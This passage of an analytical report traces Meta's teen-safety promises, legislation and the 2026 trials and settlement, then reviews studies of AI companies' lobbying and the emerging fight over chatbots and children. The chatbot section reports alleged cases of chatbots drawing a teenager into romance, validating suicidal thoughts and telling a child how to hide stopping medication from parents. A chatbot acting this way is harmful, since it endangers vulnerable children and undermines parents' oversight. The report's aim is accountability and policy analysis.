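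The company was also planning a version of Instagram for children under 13. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general asked it to drop the plan, but it continued. Mosseri announced a pause on 27 September, two weeks after The Wall Street Journal began publishing Haugen's documents and three days before a Senate hearing. He still defended the idea, arguing that children under 13 were already lying about their age to join Instagram and might be safer on a version built for them. The pause was a real concession, but it did not affect teenagers already using the app.

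That December, Mosseri told the Senate that an industry body should set standards for checking ages, designing products for young people and building parental controls. He said companies should have to meet those standards to keep some of their Section 230 protection. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, replied that self-policing depends on trust, and that the trust was gone.

Instagram's Teen Accounts, announced on 17 September 2024, were a bigger step. Instagram made the accounts of users under 18 private, limited who could message them, reminded them to leave after an hour a day and silenced notifications at night. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen these settings. Australia's prime minister had promised a minimum age a week earlier, and a US House committee was due to vote on the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) the next day. Meta had plenty of reason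 to want something to show lawmakers that month, but a launch of this size takes months to prepare, so the timing does not prove that Meta chose the date for that reason.

Meta also tried to shift the job of checking ages to other companies. In November 2023 it called for a federal law requiring app stores to get a parent's approval before a child under 16 downloads an app, and Zuckerberg repeated the request to the Senate two months later. Apple and Google objected that they would have to collect data about families even when a child only wanted a weather app. Texas and Louisiana followed Utah in passing such laws in 2025. Meta says it will keep pressing for more after its settlement with the states, according to The Next Web's *Meta is holding back $5.3bn*.

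### What governments did

| Place | Rule | Passed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Design code for online services that children use | 2020 | Applied from September 2021 |
| California | Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | 2022 | A federal judge blocked it in September 2023 |
| Arkansas | Age checks and parental consent | 2023 | A federal judge blocked it in August 2023 |
| Britain | Online Safety Act | 2023 | Main duties to protect children applied from July 2025 |
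| Mississippi | Age checks and parental consent | 2024 | The Supreme Court let the state enforce it in August 2025 while a lawsuit continued |
| US Senate | KOSA | 2024 (Senate only) | The House did not vote on it |
| California | Limits on "addictive" feeds | 2024 | An appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025 |
| Australia | Minimum age of 16 | 2024 | Applied from December 2025 |
| Texas | Age checks by app stores | 2025 | A federal judge blocked it in December 2025 |

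The Kids Online Safety Act would have required platforms to take reasonable care that their design features did not contribute to harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. Microsoft, Snap and X supported it, but Meta did not. A House committee approved a weaker version, but House leaders never brought it to a vote. Speaker Mike Johnson said he was worried about free speech. Some groups on the left feared that conservative officials would use the law against material for gay and transgender teenagers, while some on the right feared that officials would use it against opponents of abortion.

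The sponsors reintroduced KOSA in May 2025. That December, House Republicans proposed a version that dropped the duty of care and would have overridden state laws. Congress had enacted neither by the time Meta settled with the states in August 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, writing in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, describes the settlement as a quick route to a framework that lawmakers had "long sought but could not require".

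A member of Congress could hold any of these objections and still think Instagram is dangerous. Meta's reassurance may have made it easier for hesitant members to let the bill fail. But Meta also spent about $24m on federal lobbying in 2024, more than in any previous year, which may have mattered as much.

State legislators were not reassured, since they kept passing laws. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued to stop many of these laws, and judges who blocked them usually did so because the laws restricted speech. Meta's safety tools played a small part in these cases. NetChoice told courts that parents could already use the platforms' own controls, and some judges treated those controls as a less restrictive alternative to a law, much as the Supreme Court had treated video game ratings.

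Britain and California are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. California modelled its 2022 act on the British design code, and Meta described its safeguards in much the same way to both. A few weeks before the British code took effect, Instagram began making new accounts for under-16s private by default. A judge blocked California's act on First Amendment grounds, so the difference in constitutions explains the delay there far better than anything Meta said.

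Some delays had causes other than free-speech law. The British government published its plan for what became the Online Safety Act in April 2019, and the main duties to protect children took effect more than six years later. Changes of prime minister and disputes over encryption and lawful speech took up much of that time. The act lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. For Meta in 2025, the maximum would have been about $20bn.

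Australia moved quickly because the government and the main opposition party both wanted a minimum age. Its law makes no exception for children whose parents consent, and a platform that fails to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s off faces fines of up to A$49.5m (about US$32m). Parliament passed the law although Meta had just launched Teen Accounts there and argued for checks by app stores instead. By January 2026 platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

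### The trials of 2026

In the United States, attorneys general and private plaintiffs got further than legislators. A group of attorneys general investigated Meta after the 2021 newspaper reports, and dozens of states sued it in 2023. New Mexico sued separately that year, after law enforcement agents posed as children on Instagram and Facebook. According to Daily Citizen's *Juries in California, New Mexico Rule Against Meta*, the agents' accounts received unsolicited sexually explicit content.

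In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375m for violating the state's consumer-protection law. The jury imposed the maximum of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. A judge in Santa Fe then considered the state's request for changes to the platforms. Insurance Journal reports that in August the judge compared Meta to a polluting factory and ordered it to pay $567m towards reducing harm to young people in the state. The judge also required limits on teenagers' time and notifications. The two sums total $942m, in a state of about 2 million people.

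The first trial over an individual user's injuries began in Los Angeles in January. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said that more than a decade of nonstop use of Instagram, YouTube and other sites had caused her anxiety, depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. In March the jury found Meta and Google liable for negligent design and awarded her $6m, including $4.2m from Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

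An award of $6m is trivial for either company, but more than 3,000 people and families in the United States have brought similar claims. If each won as much, the total would exceed $18bn. Many will probably lose or settle for less, but the verdict showed that a jury would blame an app's design for a young person's illness, even though scientists dispute whether social media harms teenagers on average.

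School districts have sued social media companies, saying the platforms have left them to pay for a mental health crisis among their pupils. The first of these cases to approach trial came from Breathitt County, Kentucky. Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled it in May 2026, and Meta settled about a week later on undisclosed terms, so Zuckerberg and Mosseri did not have to testify in June. About 1,200 other districts still had cases pending, and Claims Journal cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that these could in theory cost the companies almost $400bn. The next school district trial is due in February 2027.

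The states' trial began in Oakland on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing its apps to encourage compulsive use and misleading the public about the risks. Twenty-nine states, including those four, also accused it of collecting data from children under 13 in breach of COPPA. In June Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to end the case before trial. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that she found real disputes of fact about deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about under-13s.

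On 25 August the states' lawyers showed an Instagram design director a 2023 slide deck he had helped write about responding to government regulation. One slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." He said he did not remember writing it. The two sides sent the judge a settlement at six the next morning. *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (Daily Journal, 2026) reports that she questioned the lawyers about it in court and later that day entered the consent judgment, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce.

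### What the consent judgment requires

Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1bn to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026). Of this, up to $16.7bn is for the main lawsuit and $459m is for other privacy claims. News accounts gave totals from $16.7bn to $18bn, depending on what they counted. Adding $75m in legal fees gives $17.2bn, and Meta's own figure of $18bn also includes a separate deal with Texas worth about $1bn. Florida refused to join because its attorney general thought the terms too weak, and New Mexico had already won its own case.

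Only $12.19bn of the $17.1bn is guaranteed, and Meta will pay it over ten years. The remaining $5bn or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar limits and comparable payments. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the rivals can meet the requirement on limits by settling, by becoming subject to equivalent laws, or by complying voluntarily, with verification. If they do, Meta's own limits on teenagers would also become stricter.

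| | Teen Accounts in 2024 | Judgment, in any case | Judgment, if rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily use | Reminder to leave after 60 minutes | Two hours across Instagram and Facebook combined | 60 minutes on each |
| Night | Notifications off, 10pm to 7am | Apps blocked, midnight to 6am; notifications off, 10pm to 7am | Apps blocked, 10pm to 7am |
| Who can loosen the limits | Parents of under-16s; older teenagers themselves | Parents of all under-18s | Parents of all under-18s |
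| How long the daily limit lasts | Meta's choice | Five years | Ten years |

The stricter daily limit still allows a teenager who uses both apps to spend two hours a day on them. Time spent on messaging and long videos does not count towards the two-hour limit, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. A 2023 Gallup survey found that American teenagers averaged a little under an hour a day on Instagram, so the limit will mostly affect the heaviest users, who are also the most likely to have trouble stopping.

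Meta must also silence notifications during school hours, hide like counts from teenagers, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery and answer 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. Meta has a year to build a system that sorts users by age and meets set accuracy standards. In ABC News' *Meta's new rules for kids go further, but critics say not enough* (2026), Béjar, who criticised much of the settlement, called this part "reasonably good" because it includes targets and independent testing.

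The judgment leaves the main recommendation system in place. Teenagers can choose a feed that does not use their personal data, but they have to switch it on, and Meta's experience with "Take a Break" suggests that few will. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the states in an earlier appeal, says in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that much of the settlement orders Meta to do what it had already promised. That is a fair criticism of the terms' ambition, but it understates the change for parents, because a court can now enforce promises that Meta used to be free to drop.

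Some critics call the deal "regulatory capture via litigation", a phrase that AEI, a free-market think tank, lists among the objections. Capture is an odd word for terms that Meta accepted in the second week of a trial it had tried to prevent, but Meta did help write the rules. It would also gain if its competitors accepted similar terms, as DuPont gained from the ban on chlorofluorocarbons. The states have a reason to seek such terms as well, because the deal's extra payments apply state by state, and each state earns more from Meta if the competitors accept them. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the extra payments would ever fall due, because the competitors were not parties to the case.

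The agreement also avoided the constitutional problem that had stopped legislators. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked California from requiring platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, yet Meta has now agreed to do so nationwide. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) quotes Kate Ruane, a free-expression lawyer, who doubts that even the users whose access the deal restricts could challenge it in court. A legislature would also have had to debate the risks of these measures in public. Ruane fears that age checks will mean more surveillance of everyone, and that limits on sexual content could spread to material about gay and transgender identity or reproductive health.

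### How large the payment is

The settlement's guaranteed $12.19bn equals 22 days of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201bn, and the full $17.1bn equals 31 days. Spread over ten years, the guaranteed payments equal about 0.6 per cent of 2025 revenue a year, and the full amount about 0.85 per cent. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, ten equal annual payments totalling $12.19bn are worth about $8.6bn today. Meta's shares closed up about 1 per cent on the day of the settlement, according to Newsday (2026).

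Investors may have been relieved that a much larger loss was no longer possible. Meta had calculated that penalties at trial could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that unlikely or even impossible (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

Total revenue is a poor guide to whether Meta profited from the delay, because most of it doesn't come from American teenagers. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2023 that Instagram earned about $4.8bn in 2022 from advertising to Americans under 18. Strict rules from the autumn of 2021 would have cost Meta about $12bn over five years if they had halved that income, which is close to the guaranteed payment, or about $6bn if they had cut it by a quarter.

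Limits like those in the judgment would probably have cost less than a quarter, since many teenagers would never reach them. If so, Meta has promised the states more than it earned from the delay, and it still faces claims from individuals and school districts. This calculation leaves out the value of teenagers who stay on as adult customers. It also attributes the whole payment to the delay, although Meta might have had to pay for some of its past conduct even if Congress had passed a law in 2021.

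### What the reassurance changed

The evidence that Meta's reassurance delayed legislation is strongest for Congress, where Meta kept announcing new safeguards and no law followed, but even there it is weak. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act almost unanimously after years of such announcements, and the House leaders who stopped it cited concerns about free speech. State legislators rejected the reassurance and passed laws, which judges then delayed. Australia heard the reassurance too and legislated within weeks of the launch of Teen Accounts. If reassurance had been the main cause of delay, it should have slowed the state legislatures and Australia as well.

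There is better evidence that Meta's statements increased the amount it finally paid. New Mexico's attorney general said the verdict held Meta accountable for "misleading parents", and deception was central to the four states' case in Oakland. False statements about a company's own product also get much less First Amendment protection than the content on a platform, so the states could sue over Meta's public promises without relying on the kind of law judges had been blocking.

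But the statements were only part of the cases. The Los Angeles jury punished negligent design, and the COPPA claims concerned data collection, so Meta would have faced both even if it had said nothing about safety. The main payment in the settlement covers deception, design and children's data together, so the share attributable to the statements is unknown. Reassuring statements also created this liability only if they were misleading. The states would have had a weaker basis for their deception claims if Meta had announced "Take a Break" and also published how many teenagers used it.

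Disclosures and lawsuits explain the order of events in the United States better than companies' reassurances do. Meta paused Instagram Kids only after the leak, although the attorneys general had already written to it. The states also opened their investigation after the leak, and used court powers to obtain more documents. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that Meta settled because it faced more damaging evidence and Zuckerberg's testimony. She opposes Meta and is guessing at its motives, but the timing fits her explanation.

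The documents did more damage because of what Meta had said publicly. An internal finding that some girls feel worse on Instagram is awkward for any company, but it is evidence of deception only if the company has publicly played the problem down. Governments outside the United States did not need a leak or a trial to act. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, began pushing for an age limit after his wife read Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, and Australia's national government took up the idea within months.

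American teenagers waited longest for binding limits because the House would not vote and judges blocked many state laws. Both obstacles would have existed even if Meta had kept quiet, although its trade association helped create the second by suing. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers should not expect the same "5-7 years" to work out how to treat children and teenagers.

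## Studies of what AI companies told lawmakers

Between May 2023 and September 2024, a US Senate subcommittee under Richard Blumenthal held six hearings on AI oversight. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed all six, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, to identify the ideas about AI that companies and senators shared.

### Three accounts of AI in the Senate

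The witnesses included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, executives of Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM, professors, news publishers and a state election official. Leach writes that they "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives. But the study's table lists 21 witnesses and assigns only eight to the technology industry alone. It places three more in both industry and research, and two had left the industry. Three of the eight ran small companies that sell tools for detecting deepfakes, so they stood to gain from a law against deepfakes.

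Leach marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them by theme and wrote notes on recurring ideas. Leach drew on Steven Lukes's argument that powerful people can shape what others believe their own interests to be, and on Langdon Winner's argument that early assumptions about a technology limit later choices about it. Leach found three accounts of AI that company representatives often gave and senators repeated.

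The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he hoped its tools would one day help cure cancer, but said current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that caveat. Leach argues that such talk makes present harms seem justified by the promised benefits.

The second account is that AI is inevitable. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said, "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." Blumenthal told the second hearing that he did not expect a pause in AI development, because companies were in a gold rush. People who accept this account stop asking whether to limit AI and instead discuss how companies should release it.

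Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American AI companies serve the country's values and help it compete with China. This belief resembles the "Regulation Sacrifice" that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* criticises. Leach puts IBM's request for "precision regulation" under AI nationalism. Precision regulation sets rules for particular uses of AI instead of for the technology itself, which puts more of the duties on the hospital or bank that uses a model and fewer on the company that built it.

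All three accounts favour lighter rules, but Congress's experience with social media gave senators a reason to want stricter ones. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media", Blumenthal said at the first hearing, and he wanted it to act on AI before the harm was done. Altman told the senators that OpenAI, unlike social media companies, did not depend on advertising and was not trying to get people to use its product more and more. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Leach looked for ideas that companies raised and senators took up, so could easily have missed the comparison with social media, which senators raised themselves.

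Blumenthal believed that AI is inevitable, but he still did not favour light rules. In September 2023 he and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed requiring developers of powerful models to have a licence.

The dates also weaken the idea that senators learned these accounts from the witnesses. Leach quotes Dally's remark about the genie and then Senator Cory Booker's use of the same metaphor, but Booker spoke in May 2023, four months before Dally did in September. Senator Chris Coons raised the values built into Chinese AI at the first hearing, eleven months before the head of a deepfake-detection company warned the subcommittee against China's approach to regulation. Both senators may have picked up these ideas from companies elsewhere, but the hearings don't show that.

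### How companies reach lawmakers

Testimony is only the public part of what companies tell lawmakers. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with experts about the rest, held in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staffer, a former staffer, academics and people at think tanks in the United States, Britain and the European Union. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

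| Channel | What companies do | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby at meetings and dinners and through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research or supply the computing power it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold some facts and publicise favourable examples | 9 |
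| Status | Benefit from officials' respect for executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give to campaigns or offer speaking invitations | 4 |

Companies can set the agenda by steering a discussion towards engineering. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

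Grantmakers at a technology foundation drew a lesson from Facebook, which had let advertisers target housing ads by race. They said rules had gone unenforced online for as long as ten years because officials did not understand what was happening, and that each year without enforcement made the neglect seem more normal.

The counts measure how many experts considered a channel important, which may differ from how much it changed policy. An expert can easily notice a lobbying campaign but may never hear about a private promise of a job. The counts are also out of date. Experts named donations in only four interviews, but in August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100m.

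Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on AI. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that would shut out small competitors. Only three discussed the effect on competition.

### Safety measures as grounds for exemption

Companies can also use a technical safeguard as an argument against a legal duty. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes two ways to do this. A company can design a product so that existing law no longer covers part of it, or it can point to its safeguards when it asks lawmakers to write a new law differently. The paper does not claim that the safeguards fail to protect people. Encrypted messaging, for example, keeps out eavesdroppers and spares the company from answering requests for messages it cannot read.

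Their clearest example is Google's 2021 reply to a European Commission consultation on the draft AI Act. The draft required developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for errors and bias, and to give officials access to it. Google asked the Commission to prioritize privacy techniques such as federated learning, in which each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's data and sends back only the changes to the model. The company combines the changes from many phones and never receives the data. Google argued that a developer working this way would find it hard to prove that its data met the requirements, or to show the data to officials.

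Google had a point, and the design does improve privacy, because a thief who breaks into the company's servers will not find users' messages there. But the developer chose that design, which made the duty hard to meet, and officials could check for bias in other ways. They could require the developer to test the finished model on separate data from different groups, or to run the checks on the phones and report only the totals. The conflict between privacy and inspection is therefore a reason to change the duty rather than drop it. The final Act does not explicitly exempt these privacy techniques.

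Google had more success with another request in the same reply. It asked that the law leave out open-source software, arguing that such software matters to innovation. The Act, adopted in 2024, exempts open-source AI systems unless they fall under its rules on high-risk uses, banned uses or transparency. Yew and Judge present this as Google getting what it asked for. But independent programmers and open-source groups had also asked for an exemption, so the Act might have contained one without Google's reply.

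Companies also argue that safety testing is too new for detailed laws. In 2024 Anthropic wrote about SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models, that the immaturity of testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge consider this argument circular because companies describe their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety policies but too immature to support a law.

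The two statements can both be true, because a company can usually revise its own test faster than a legislature can. But a law could require companies to test their models, publish the method and follow their own plan without prescribing the test, so they would be free to improve it.

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examined 75 public documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The companies divided responsibility for safety among themselves, users and governments, but seldom made clear who would answer for harm after it happened. Google advised governments to be cautious about new liability rules and to change the law only after thorough research showed that existing law had failed. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", but in the same document urged governments to act promptly.

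De and colleagues searched each company's website for words such as "safety" and "trust" and took the top 25 results, so their findings describe what the public would read. A company may tell a legislator's staff something different. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

### What companies and their critics send to regulators

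US agencies generally have to invite public comments before they adopt a rule. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They found that AI companies gave agencies little technical evidence, even though the companies know more about their products than officials do. They used a language model to extract every source that a comment cited, and then compared comments of equal length.

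| Who commented | All sources (business = 1) | Research articles (business = 1) | Legal sources (business = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies describe their experience and their associations make the legal case. Anyone who reads only the companies' own comments will therefore underestimate the industry's effort.

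More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations. Ten of the 38 were businesses, and the rest were civil society groups, universities and trade associations. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64 per cent had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

The number of citations is a poor measure of how useful a comment is. A company that reports how often its own product fails may help an agency more than a professor who cites twenty articles. Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", people who give officials more options, because these groups cite many kinds of source. But a group can cite thirty sources that all support its own side, and the study did not record which policy each comment favoured. It also left out more than 10,000 comments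 shorter than two pages, about 80 per cent of them from individuals.

### What state committees wrote

*Regulating AI* examines 18 state committee reports that policymakers wrote after hearing from companies and others. It scores how fully each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas. For government services, benefits received 83 per cent of the maximum score and risks 58 per cent. Several reports discussed AI's benefits for farming, but none mentioned any risks. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and 3 from civic groups.

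The evidence that the committees thought AI was inevitable is weaker. *Regulating AI* says that the reports consistently described AI as unavoidable, but it does not count how many did. Most of the passages it quotes say only that AI is transformative. New Jersey came closest to calling AI inevitable when it warned that the learning curve for generative AI "is too steep to allow delay", but it meant the state government's own use of the technology.

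Their belief that policy could reduce the risks is much clearer, and most gave responsible governance as a reason for their work. A state that thinks it can't stop AI from spreading may want rules even more.

None of the reports discussed the risk that AI might pursue goals that conflict with human ones, a risk that appears in 48 per cent of the research literature that *Regulating AI* used for comparison. Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had both signed the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, so if the committees took their views from companies, they took only the reassuring ones.

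### What would show that companies changed the rules

When companies and lawmakers say the same thing, the companies may have persuaded the lawmakers, both may have heard it elsewhere, or it may be true. Dally was right that nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have copied it. But governments may still be able to limit later, larger models, because training those takes huge numbers of specialised chips that few companies can make. Researchers who study testimony should therefore check whether a statement is correct as well as who made it.

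Researchers' own views can also affect how they interpret testimony. Leach cites the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, whose *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that a new "common sense" has made AI's current course "appear inevitable". This is close to what Leach then found in the hearings. A researcher who shared Dickinson's doubts about new technology laws might read IBM's request for precision regulation as sensible restraint. One remedy is to have two people with opposing views code the same passages separately, without knowing who was speaking, and report how often they agree. Leach's study had one author and does not report a rate of agreement.

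Researchers can show a company's influence on a law by tracing the law's wording back to the company. In 2019 USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity compared state bills with model bills written by companies and interest groups. They found more than 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that legislators had copied largely from these models, and over 2,100 of them became law. A researcher could do the same for AI by dating every company submission, comparing it with each successive draft of a bill, and looking for wording that entered the bill only after the company proposed it.

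The researcher would also have to find out who else wanted each change. Suppose a company asks for 20 changes to a bill and lawmakers make 12 of them, an apparent success rate of 60 per cent. If consumer groups also asked for 9 of those 12, the company alone requested only 3. If the company was alone in requesting 11 of the original 20, its success rate on those was 3 out of 11, or 27 per cent. To interpret that figure, the researcher would need the same rate for the consumer groups.

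An official reply to a company does not prove influence either. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a public comment. Love suggests that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court.

Comparing texts will miss much of what the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about most. If a company persuades a committee chair not to introduce a bill, there is no wording to compare, and a conversation over dinner may leave no record. Emails and marked-up drafts, such as Google's edits to state bills on chatbots, are more useful than testimony because they show who asked for which words, and when.

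## AI chatbots and children: safety features, bills and lobbying

Bills on chatbots and children are a good source of that kind of evidence, because companies and campaigners have fought over particular words in them. The controversy behind them resembles the one over Instagram but has moved much faster. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a parent first sued over a teenager's death less than two years later, and California had a law by October 2025.

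### How the dangers became public

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that one of the app's chatbots had drawn him into a romantic relationship and that the company had done too little to protect children. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected that defence at an early stage and let Garcia sue over the app as a defective product, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They later settled, so no jury decided whether Garcia's allegations were true.

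In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died that April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times.

The same month, Reuters published extracts from Meta's internal chatbot rules, a document of more than 200 pages that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real, called the passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI allege that safeguards were missing or failed, whereas Meta's staff had approved rules permitting the behaviour, which is harder to reconcile with a claim that the company had the risk under control.

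In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies. They passed on parents' reports that chatbots had pursued romantic relationships with children, and had told a child who had stopped taking prescribed medication how to hide it from their parents.

These reports do not show how common such conversations are. *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 64 per cent of American teenagers said they had used chatbots, mostly to look things up or get help with schoolwork. About 12 per cent, or roughly 2.5 million teenagers, had turned to one for emotional support or advice. Even a failure rate of one in a thousand would affect about 2,500 of them.

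### How fast the companies acted

| Product | What drew attention | Main steps for teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Haugen's documents, September 2021 | Teen Accounts, September 2024 |
| Character.AI | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | No open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 |
| ChatGPT | The Raines' lawsuit, August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025; age estimates, January 2026; ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 |
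| Meta's chatbots | Reuters' report, August 2025 | Parental controls announced, October 2025; AI characters withdrawn from teenagers, announced January 2026 |

OpenAI automatically places users in ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age from 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. O'Leary (2026) explains in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that these users cannot turn off the protections. The rules forbid the chatbot to hold romantic conversations or claim to be human. OpenAI has avoided the main weakness of Instagram's "Take a Break", which was that teenagers had to switch it on themselves.

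Huamani and Ortutay of the Associated Press say AI companies have moved "somewhat more quickly" than social media companies. OpenAI introduced teen accounts almost four years after launching ChatGPT, while Meta introduced them twelve years after buying Instagram. Measured from the event that drew public attention in each case, the delay was one year for OpenAI and three for Meta.

Both comparisons make OpenAI look quick, but they leave out how fast ChatGPT spread. It reached 100 million monthly users in about two months, according to Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025). Instagram took more than two years. A year's delay early in ChatGPT's life therefore exposed far more people than the same delay early in Instagram's.

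AI companies also had the advantage of coming after social media. By 2025 they could copy its parental controls, age checks and private defaults, and they had seen what lawsuits were doing to Meta. Their speed in adding safeguards may owe more to Meta's legal trouble than to greater concern for children.

### Whether the safeguards work

On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. Seven weeks later, Altman gave a clear example of the claim that AI risk is manageable. He wrote that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax ChatGPT's restrictions, including by allowing erotica for verified adults.

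Later that month, OpenAI reported that its updated model behaved as intended in 91 per cent of deliberately difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, an improvement from 77 per cent. OpenAI designed and graded the test itself. The company also estimated that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This does not mean that ChatGPT made them ill, since any service with 800 million users will have many who are unwell.

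Outside testers have found gaps in chatbots' safety features. Soon after OpenAI introduced parental controls, a Washington Post columnist got round them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. In November 2025 Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI were unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. The chatbots responded well to explicit mentions of suicide in short exchanges but often missed warning signs spread over a long conversation. In January 2026 Common Sense Media found that the "Kids Mode" of xAI's Grok still produced harmful material. Nobody seems to have tested ChatGPT for Teens as thoroughly as Béjar's team tested Instagram's tools.

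Chatbots are also harder to test than Instagram's blocks on search terms, because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. Suppose a chatbot fails in one long conversation out of 200. A tester who holds 50 such conversations has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no failure, but across a million of them the chatbot would fail about 5,000 times.

Automatic protection also depends on guessing ages correctly. For example, if 10 of every 100 users were teenagers and the software classified 90 per cent of each age group correctly, it would put 9 teenagers and 9 adults in the teen version and miss one teenager. Half of the restricted users would be adults with reason to complain. The company could satisfy them by making the software less cautious, but it would then miss more teenagers.

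### California's first law and the veto

In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill on companion chatbots and vetoed another on the same day. SB 243, which he signed, defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The definition can include general products such as ChatGPT. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human. People injured by a violation can sue.

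The bill originally required outside audits. TechNet, a technology trade association, told legislators in 2026 that they had removed this requirement "following industry engagement". A lobby group may exaggerate its own success, but TechNet named both the request and the change, which makes its account better evidence of influence than most testimony.

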